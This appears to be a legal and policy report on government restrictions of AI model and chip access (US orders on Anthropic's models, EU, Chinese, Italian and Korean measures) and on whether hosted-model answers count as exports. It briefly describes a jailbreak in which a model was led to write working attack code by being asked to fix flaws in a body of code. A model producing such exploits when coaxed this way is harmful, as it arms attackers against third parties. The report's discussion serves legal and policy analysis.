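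The European Union objected on the day the Biden administration announced the rule. Only ten of its 27 member states were in the top tier, although goods and companies move freely among all of them. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They said they had already shared their concerns with the outgoing administration and would raise them with the next one.

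The Europeans had some chance to speak, but it did not change their position in the tiers. The four months' notice was more useful because it gave them and the chip companies time to lobby a new administration before anyone had to comply.

#### Whether the government rescinded the rule

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. As of 12 May 2026 the rule had not been rescinded, although many accounts say it was. The department told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until officials formally repealed it.

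The department added to the confusion when it "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF version of the same press release. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Officials had described the planned rule as rescinding portions of the framework.

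GAO also decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that an instruction not to enforce any part of the rule against anyone went further, because it suspended the licence requirements in practice.

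This matters to companies that acted on the press release. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case over a breach, though a company could argue that it relied on the department's announcement. The rule had published criteria and a long notice period, yet a company shipping chips to Poland in 2026 still could not be certain which law it would be held to.

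### China's draft controls of October 2026

Chinese officials were considering their own limits soon after the US order ended. In early July 2026 they met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the discussions more urgent.

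The commerce and science ministries' proposal of 16 October was milder for most foreign users. Their draft, open for public comment until 15 November, adds 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that using a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API would not be restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the controls would not cover API access, but says they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology.

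Beijing's approach is close to the AI Diffusion Rule and almost the reverse of the June order. It would control transfers of the technology but not hosted access. A Chinese developer might need a licence to install a closed model in a Jakarta bank's own data centre, but the bank could use the same model over the internet without one. A Chinese company running the model abroad on its own cloud could face lighter controls.

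Outsiders can check at least one of the draft's criteria, a model's size. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the restricted category could include models with 2 trillion parameters or more, which would cover Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The parameter count, roughly the number of weights in a model, is only a rough guide to danger. The ministries would also restrict models with certain world-leading capabilities, a standard that may shift whenever a competitor improves.

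China would ban outright the export of two kinds of AI technology: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Technology that is already public would be exempt, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. New open-source releases could qualify for automatic licences. China would therefore keep formal control over future open-weight models even if it licensed nearly all of them.

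The commerce ministry said publicly, in general terms, that it wanted to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It denied targeting any country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the move could be a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. Both explanations may be right, since a government can use a routine catalogue revision to respond to a rival.

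One part of the measure took effect without notice. From 16 October, the day the draft appeared, exporters had to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) found little sign that ordinary foreign users would lose access.

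The ministries thus heard from developers before publishing the draft and from the public afterwards. There are no reports that they consulted foreign governments about the draft. Chan reports that China and the United States were setting up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, but a planned export restriction is not such an incident.

### Bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

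Governments have also acted suddenly to keep foreign models out. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, without first hearing from the company. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing users' data, so it blocked the service in Italy within about a day.

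The Garante published the order and its reasons on 31 March. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, sometimes produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. The order named the provisions of EU data protection law that these practices appeared to breach. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response or face a fine.

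Twelve days after the first order, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting it. OpenAI had until 30 April to change the legal basis for training, explain how it used data and let people object to that use. It had longer to introduce a full system of age checks. The company met enough of the conditions to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, four weeks after the shutdown. The ban lasted longer than the US order of June 2026, but the conditions for lifting it were public for most of that time.

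Italian users had no more warning than Anthropic's customers did. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that some people quickly regained access to ChatGPT. The study measured the quantity of code, not its quality.

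Other European regulators enforced the same law but did not order a shutdown. They set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, two weeks after Italy acted. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. An EU office would have made the regulator in that country the lead authority.

Italy acted even more broadly against DeepSeek's chatbot. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply "completely insufficient" and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It again published its reasons, but set no end date.

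DeepSeek had at least received questions before the order, though its customers had no warning. Unlike an order against Fable 5, the ban left Italians able to run DeepSeek's main models without the company, because DeepSeek had published their weights.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a gentler approach two weeks later. It had written to DeepSeek with questions at the end of January, and the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. DeepSeek then accepted the regulator's recommendation to withdraw its app from Korean app stores from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. In April the regulator reported, among other things, that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

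Australia's February 2025 ban on DeepSeek was in one way even narrower, since it covered only government systems and devices. The government said DeepSeek posed an unacceptable security risk but gave little technical detail. Civil servants could still use it on their own phones, so the ban was closer to an employer's rule about office equipment than to blocking a whole population from using a model.

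Italy could be open more easily than the Commerce Department could, because disclosing a missing privacy notice doesn't help attackers. But the Garante also published its legal basis and its conditions for lifting the ban, and the Commerce Department could have published its own without exposing the method in Amazon's report.

### GPT-5.6 and requests backed by a threat

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 is harder to classify. The company first showed the model's abilities to the US government and, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners known to officials. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability "in the coming weeks".

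Formally, nobody had ordered OpenAI to limit the release. The executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and its voluntary review could last no more than 30 days. As HSF Kramer points out, the government had not yet published the procedures or definitions for that review. OpenAI could in principle have declined and released the model to everyone.

But Anthropic's models were still under export controls that day. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of similar controls makes it very risky for a developer to refuse a review that is voluntary "on its face". Chicago Policy Review cites the release as an example of how Washington can influence access without a formal prohibition.

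American courts have faced a similar problem in free speech cases, where officials pressure a private company to silence someone they could not lawfully silence themselves. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court asked whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action. It considered the official's powers, the wording, and how the company interpreted the message. The case does not govern export controls, but its test is useful here because a message can count as a threat even if the official calls it a request.

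The context of the GPT-5.6 request suggests coercion, because two weeks earlier a voluntary request to Anthropic had turned into an order within hours. However, the wording of the request to OpenAI is unknown, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company. OpenAI's friendly statement doesn't show whether it agreed freely, since a developer might make such a statement out of conviction or because it hoped for quick approval.

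Whether OpenAI felt threatened hardly matters to the people left waiting. If the company would otherwise have opened GPT-5.6 to the public that day, a government measure kept them from using it, and that is an access restriction. OpenAI's own statement supports this reading, since the company attributed the limited release to the government. However, it might have staged the release anyway for its own safety reasons.

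A request has advantages over an order like the one in June. Nobody had built GPT-5.6 into their work yet, so no hospital or software company had to replace it overnight. Officials could examine the model before hundreds of millions of people had it. A delay of some weeks also harms users less than a sudden withdrawal.

An informal restriction is also much harder to challenge. Legion LegalTech could ask a court to set aside the order against Anthropic because it came in a signed, dated letter that stated its legal basis. A company in Canada that wanted GPT-5.6 had no such document to contest. An informal measure can still come with reasons, however. The South Korean regulator also relied on a recommendation that DeepSeek accepted, but it explained the problem to the public and later published its findings.

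### The 2023 arrangement on chipmaking equipment

The United States has negotiated technology restrictions with allies when it could not make them work alone. In October 2022 it limited exports to China of American machines for making advanced chips. Companies in Japan and the Netherlands made competing or complementary machines. These companies included the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. If they kept selling to China, American manufacturers would lose customers with little effect on China.

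After months of talks, the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its text. Each allied government then acted under its own law. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the plan in March, and the licence requirement took effect on 1 September. Japan published draft rules covering 23 types of equipment at the end of March, invited comments and applied the rules from 23 July. Neither country named China as the target.

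Park writes that the United States persuaded Japan to adopt restrictions after a surge in equipment exports to China, and that the decision was controversial in Tokyo. Some politicians and business leaders feared that China would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose important customers. Consultation let the Japanese government weigh these risks and write its own rules, although the risks remained.

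The notice also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to a backlog of older orders, so the figures do not show how much of it the notice caused. Stockpiling is less of a problem with a hosted model, because users cannot store access to it. But they could use a notice period to collect answers for distillation or to exploit a jailbreak while it still worked.

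The United States still acted unilaterally after the arrangement. In October 2023 it extended its own controls to some older ASML machines on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing those machines a year later.

The arrangement is the only case here in which a government secured other states' agreement before their companies had to comply, and it did so because it needed their cooperation. Park's argument that Washington cannot slow China's progress without allied suppliers applies to chips, which depend on companies in several countries, but much less to a model that one American company runs on its own servers. Commerce could carry out the June order without foreign help, so the strongest practical reason for consulting allies about equipment did not apply.

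### The cases side by side

The table lists the measures in the order governments adopted or proposed them. "None known" means there is no public record of consultation, though private conversations may have taken place.

| Measure and instrument | Who lost access | Notice | Public criteria | Consultation beforehand | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | Buyers of A100 and H100 chips in China and Russia | None | None at first; thresholds followed in October | None known | A general rule replaced it within six weeks |
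| Chipmaking equipment, 2023: an understanding, then Japanese and Dutch licence rules | Mainly Chinese chipmakers | Months | Yes, lists of equipment | The three governments negotiated | No end date; later US and Dutch extensions |
| Italian order on ChatGPT, March 2023 | People in Italy | None | General data protection law; conditions for return after 12 days | None | Four weeks; OpenAI made changes |
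| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip buyers and would-be holders of weights in most countries | About four months | Yes, country tiers and technical thresholds | EU shared concerns; no public comment first | Never enforced; not formally rescinded as of May 2026 |
| Italian order on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Users of the chatbot in Italy | None for users; questions to the company two days earlier | General data protection law | Written questions to DeepSeek | No end date |
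| South Korean recommendation on DeepSeek, February 2025 | New users of the app | None for users | General privacy law | DeepSeek agreed to the suspension | About ten weeks; downloads resumed |
| US letter to Nvidia, April 2025 | Buyers of H20 chips, mainly in China | None | None | None known | Indefinite; officials began granting licences in August |
| US letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | All foreign nationals by law; all customers in practice | None for users; hours of calls with the company | None | Anthropic only, on the day | 18 days; withdrawn after new safeguards and commitments |
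| US request on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | Not applicable, as the model was new | None | OpenAI | OpenAI expected wider release within weeks |
| Chinese draft export catalogue, October 2026 | Foreign recipients of restricted technology; not users of hosted models | 30 days for comments; registration duty at once | Yes, partly: model size and listed uses | Developers, then the public | Proposed without an end date |

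## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The legality of the June 2026 order depends largely on whether Anthropic exported its model when it sent users only the model's answers. This question did not arise when the US government stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022, because nobody disputed that sending a chip abroad is an export.

The government has not published a full legal argument. To defend the order under the provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter, it would have to show that:

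1. the models are technology that the Commerce Department can control;
2. answering a foreign user's prompt exports or releases that technology;
3. the risk of military-intelligence use justifies a licence requirement;
4. the requirement may cover every foreign person in every country.

The order as written needs all four, although a narrower one might need less. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and on this view officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That may be a sensible way to handle an uncertain danger, but it assumes that using a hosted model counts as an export.

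### Whether the models are controlled technology

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States is subject to the department's regulations, including items on no control list. Most unlisted items need no licence for most destinations, but officials can require one later, so being unlisted did not protect Fable 5.

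Model weights fit the regulations best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". However, Lutnick's letter named the models. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A control on weights alone would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

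The 2018 Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Drawings for a missile part are an example. Lutnick did not identify the controlled item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996.

#### The power over emerging technology

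Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology. The text on FindLaw supports the form of the order, since it gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. But the power covers only technology that several departments have already identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public comment.

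No such identification of the two models is publicly known, and they had been on the market for three days. The government could argue that it had already identified frontier models as a class. But a process with public comment should have left a public record, so officials could not easily rely on a secret finding.

#### The exception for published software

The regulations do not cover "published" technology and software. Technology or software counts as published if the public can get it, for example through a subscription open to anyone, without restrictions on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is a plausible defence for Anthropic.

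The exception is a weak defence for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Fable 5 was on general sale, but Anthropic sold the model's answers without publishing its weights and excluded customers in some countries. The exception suits an open-weight model much better.

Still, the exception is awkward for the government. There was no release to control unless answering prompts disclosed Fable 5's technology, and if it did, Anthropic had already disclosed that technology to any eligible member of the public who signed up.

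### Whether an answer releases the model

The regulations define an export to someone abroad as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A deemed export, which involves a foreigner inside the country, requires the release of technology or source code. A release can happen through a conversation, a written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted this definition of release when it revised its basic export terms. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a legal commentary on the change, explains that an inspection counts as a release only if it actually reveals the technology; potential access is not enough. A foreign visitor who sees the outside of a controlled machine may learn nothing about how to build it, but a release occurs if an engineer then opens the design file for the visitor.

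Someone who uses Fable 5 is more like the visitor outside the machine. The user types a question and reads an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review concludes that treating this exchange as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

#### Three opinions on cloud services

BIS had also told companies that using a computer remotely was generally not an export. In the first of three advisory opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. In 2026 Anthropic shut down its models for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality.

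The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) summarised a second opinion, in which BIS found that a cloud provider does not become a "deemed exporter" by employing foreign IT staff. The firm cautioned that both opinions covered only a limited range of situations and left most of the compliance burden on users.

The third opinion is closest to the case of a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned foreign customers who sent data to a program running on an American server and received the results without downloading the program. BIS found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program used controlled encryption. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

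These opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood its own rules, but they do not settle the question. The provider in the 2009 case supplied computing power and could not see what customers did with it, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and generates the answer. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and wrote in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" when people use software in the cloud, but did not explain when. A government lawyer could argue that although the program stays in the United States, controlled information leaves in its output.

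#### The exclusion of object code

Programmers write source code, which a computer usually translates into object code, the form that machines run and people can hardly read. The definition of a deemed export covers source code but expressly excludes object code. An employer can therefore let a foreign employee in Texas use a compiled program without making a deemed export of it.

A model's weights resemble object code because machines can run them but people cannot easily read them. If a court regarded Fable 5 as software, the exclusion for object code would help foreigners using it inside the United States. The government could avoid this result by classifying the model as technology, but it would then have to say which controlled item the technology was for. The exclusion does not apply to object code sent abroad, but Anthropic did not send its foreign customers any code.

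### Distillation and controlled answers

The government has a better argument if it relies on distillation, the training of a rival model on a hosted model's answers, than if it relies on a single conversation. It could say that a service effectively releases technology if competitors can use it to copy valuable abilities, even if the model itself stays on the server. Anthropic has complained about distillation, so it could not easily deny the danger.

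The Harvard Law Review replies by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Such reconstruction is possible, though slow and difficult, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of source code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation might prove easier or more damaging, but it shows that the possibility of copying has not been enough in the past for BIS to find a release.

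Distillation also requires a very large number of queries, so a Canadian law firm that asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract does not gain the ability to build a rival model. A licence requirement for bulk use, or for customers linked to laboratories known to copy models, would address distillation more directly.

#### Rozenshtein's argument about individual answers

Rozenshtein suggests an argument that does not depend on whether users receive the model. An answer can itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Since the user receives the answer, the government would not have to prove that the answer revealed the weights.

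This is the government's strongest argument, because it fits both the unexplained remark in the 2014 opinion and what officials said they feared. If a foreign military hacker asks a model for working attack code and receives it, calling that an export is much more plausible than saying that the hacker has received Fable 5.

But it supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's. The regulations control technology "required" for a listed item, which BIS defines as the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. They also exempt some information that defenders exchange to disclose software flaws or respond to attacks. Most answers from a general-purpose model, such as translations or summaries, have nothing to do with controlled technology.

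The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone make. The dangerous answers also did not exist yet, so a ban would have to be based on potential access, which BIS has said does not count as a release.

Rozenshtein sees the same difficulty. He writes that the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The strength of that argument depends on how serious the disputed jailbreak was.

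### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a law to control remote use when Lutnick sent his letter. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The law firm described the bill as a change from current practice, in which BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports.

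The bill's supporters were mainly worried about China renting advanced American chips that it could not buy. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that existing laws did not "explicitly" cover such access.

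The U.S. House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the law alongside exports. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It could include a foreign national in New York who uses a server in Virginia.

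If the department already had this power, much of the bill would be unnecessary. That supports the view that the law has a gap, and Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill this way. But this evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts are usually cautious about interpreting an old statute through a bill Congress has not enacted.

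The bill would fill only part of the gap. Officials would still have to show that a hosted model is an item subject to the act. One supporter told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition in the bill names no countries. A future secretary could therefore try to use the bill against customers in allied states. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations and their economic effects, but would not have to consult other governments.

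In December 2025, four senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* listed the House bill as before the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), was still urging Congress to close the "loophole" on 25 June, almost two weeks after the department had acted as though it could already control remote access.

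### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

The other provision in Lutnick's letter, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or be put to a military-intelligence use. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers countries under broader US restrictions, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

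The finding of risk is easy to defend for those countries. In Mayer Brown's view, the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding a factual basis. A court would probably hesitate to replace the government's assessment of foreign intelligence services with its own.

But the definitions are narrower than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". The users must belong to the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of armed forces or a national guard. Russia's GRU qualifies, but a different section covers other government intelligence organisations. The uses include producing, operating or repairing certain military items to support those organisations. The government would have to explain how a hacking tool fits that definition, or rely on the identity of the user.

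#### From ten countries to every country

The main difficulty is justifying a restriction on the whole world rather than only these countries. The government's best argument is the risk of diversion. A Russian officer can use a false name and a server in Canada, and the regulation covers listed military-intelligence users wherever they are. If Anthropic cannot tell who is behind an account, any foreign account might belong to such a user.

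A foreign intelligence service that can pose as a Canadian customer can also pose as an American one or steal an American customer's password. Lutnick nevertheless restricted only foreigners. On 26 June he allowed foreign employees of the listed organisations to use Mythos 5, which suggests officials were willing to rely on the organisation behind an account when they trusted it.

Global controls already exist, such as a published BIS chip rule that applies to certain foreign-made products destined "to any location worldwide". But Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence provision to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

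The provision is poorly suited to this purpose, as the normal licensing procedure shows. An applicant must disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and officials review the application with a presumption of denial. An application from Anthropic to serve a hospital in Leeds would have faced the same presumption as one to supply the GRU, even though Anthropic would have had little to disclose. In practice, the letter could have led to more flexible treatment, as the later exemptions did.

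Section 4817 also provides little support for the restriction's global scope. When the department sets the level of control on an emerging technology, it must consider which countries already face export restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. The State Department must also propose that international export control groups add the technology to their lists. Congress thus allowed the United States to act alone at first, but expected officials to distinguish between destinations and seek wider agreement.

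#### A rule on services

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could restrict help to foreign military intelligence organisations without treating that help as an export. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added controls on what US persons may do to support such organisations. The 2009 cloud opinion had already explained that a service outside the ordinary export rules could still fall under BIS's rules on US persons' activities if the provider knew the service would assist certain weapons programmes.

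This approach would suit an order to stop serving a known front company for the GRU, but not a ban on serving everyone in Canada, because the control depends on a connection to the prohibited activity.

### Why sanctions law is not an easy substitute

American sanctions law covers services more clearly than export controls do. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most sanctions, many of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a customer in Iran who uses a program on an American server. BIS may not treat this as an export of software, but the provider is still supplying a service that OFAC prohibits. OFAC's sanctions on Russia also cover some cloud-based services.

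But a sanctions programme responds to a foreign threat, over which the president has to declare a national emergency. OFAC normally targets particular countries, organisations or people, and it would be hard to describe every foreign user of Fable 5, including patients and doctors in allied countries, as part of the threat. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the letter BIS can send to one company.

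Congress has also excluded "informational materials" from the emergency powers through the Berman Amendment. Books and films are the traditional examples, but the exclusion covers information in any medium. In 2020, two federal courts temporarily blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of it. Whether a model's answer qualifies is unsettled. A poem or news summary looks like protected information, while working attack code looks more like a tool.

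The Harvard Law Review treats this limit as a disadvantage of sanctions law that the export regulations do not share. However, section 4817 bars the department from using its emerging-technology power on anything described in the same part of the emergency powers act, so the limit also affects one of the two grounds in Lutnick's letter. It does not automatically affect the other ground, military intelligence, because Congress restricted only the controls made under the emerging-technology subsection.

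### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, challenged the order on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that the order had cut off its developers in Canada. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and indicated that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes the company as an AI start-up that relied on Anthropic's models.

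Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act. In its complaint, Legion disputed that access to a hosted model was a release, and argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

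These were sensible grounds for a challenge because Congress exempted the department's functions under the 2018 act from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. That exemption makes it difficult to get a judge to reconsider how officials weighed the evidence, but a claim that they had no legal power to issue the order stands a better chance.

No judge decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once it had access again. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That is only Legion's side's description, and the government never had to answer the complaint with a ruling at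 stake.

Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a man to pursue a case over his place on the No Fly List after the government had removed him, because officials had not shown that they would keep him off it. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restoring the licence requirement. The government would probably have replied that there was nothing left to decide, as it did in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (W.D. Tex. 2023) after the State Department stopped regulating exports of files for 3-D printed guns under its arms rules.

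### If no court rules

Although the order was withdrawn, BIS can still rely on the legal theory behind it, that answering a foreign user is an export. Companies can point to BIS opinions that remote use generally is not. A provider that follows the 2009 opinion has no duty to ask customers about their citizenship, but it could suddenly need that information to comply with a new letter.

Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the order's reasoning could extend beyond chatbots to other AI services that foreigners use online, especially tools that find software flaws. It could also apply to foreign employees who develop or maintain those services, including employees in the United States. On a narrower reading, the department was concerned only with models that can produce dangerous cyber capabilities, but no ruling has established which reading is correct.

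A disputed power can be effective even if a court would eventually reject it. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties and shut its models down within hours, while Legion took 11 days to file its case. The department could send another letter, get the changes it wants and withdraw the letter before a judge rules on whether it was lawful. Foreign customers would lose access in the meantime, as they did in June.

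BIS could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing a temporary list entry for models above a stated level of capability, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then know before release which models concerned the government. But listing a model would not make every answer the model gives an export, so Congress or a court would still have to settle whether the department can control hosted access.

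## Notice, reasons and published criteria

US officials have kept secret their criteria for both the June order and the review procedure they set up over the summer, rather than publishing a list entry like the one Mayer Brown suggests. There are good reasons to act quickly and to keep some facts secret, but most of them apply to the evidence about a particular model rather than the rules for judging it.

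### The case for secrecy and speed

Suppose officials learn that a hosted model will write working attack code if users phrase the request in a certain way. Criminals may find the same phrasing at any moment, and they can reuse one working attack against many targets. If officials spend three weeks taking comments before restricting access, attackers have three weeks to use the flaw, and announcing the ban in advance gives them a reason to act sooner.

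Publishing the criteria also has drawbacks. Attackers might use a threshold to identify which models are worth jailbreaking. A developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold, as Nvidia designed chips to stay under the US export limits. Some evidence also comes from intelligence work, and if an agency learned of a threat by reading a foreign hacking group's messages, publishing them would probably end its access.

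These arguments justify withholding different facts for different lengths of time:

| Fact | Main reason to withhold it | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts used in a jailbreak | Others could copy them | Until developers have fixed the weakness |
| Intelligence sources | Targets would change their behaviour | Possibly decades |
| Questions in a government test | Developers could train models on them | As long as officials use the test |
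| Type and severity of the danger | It might hint at the method | Usually a few days |
| Legal basis, decision-maker and conditions for lifting | None that relates to security | Publish with the order |

Security researchers already set time limits on secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In June the method became less secret much sooner, because Anthropic outlined it on the first evening. The user had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. By 30 June the company had a classifier that blocked the method almost every time. The exact prompts might still have worked on another developer's model, but officials could have published how serious they thought the problem was without revealing the prompts.

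A published threshold probably wouldn't help attackers much either. Anthropic already says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so attackers know which model would be useful to them. A bigger problem is that developers may tune a model to pass the test. Officials could deal with this by announcing which abilities they will restrict but keeping the test itself secret, as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions.

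A government that acts quickly can also give reasons. On 6 January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9 aircraft, a day after a panel blew out of one in flight. Airlines had no time to comment, but the agency told them that day which part was faulty and that they had to inspect it before flying again. It approved the detailed inspection procedure on 24 January. The comparison is imperfect because publicity does not make a loose panel more dangerous, whereas it might make a flaw in an AI model more dangerous.

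In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a US federal appeals court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The court held that the government should have given the company the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but could withhold classified material. Anthropic might have had more difficulty with a similar claim, because courts have long been reluctant to recognise a right to export.

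Published criteria will sometimes miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A government can keep an emergency power for those cases and commit to giving its reasons within a fixed number of days of using it.

### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, six days after the order, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two are Democrats and two are Republicans. Their questions are a useful checklist for any sudden restriction. They offered to hear sensitive answers at a classified meeting.

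| Subject | What the members asked | What the public has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (questions 1 and 2) | Which laws did the department rely on, and did it follow the notice and interagency procedure? | Lutnick cited two legal grounds. An official said there had been no interagency review |
| Evidence (3 and 4) | What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and who evaluated the model? | An official cited a government evaluation and named CAISI, but no report is public |
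| Equal treatment (5 and 12) | Can other models do the same, and will their developers get letters too? | Anthropic reproduced the findings with other models. Anonymous officials said rivals fell short of Mythos |
| Chance to remedy (6 and 7) | When did officials first raise the concern, and could the developer fix it first? | The two sides give conflicting accounts of calls on 12 June |
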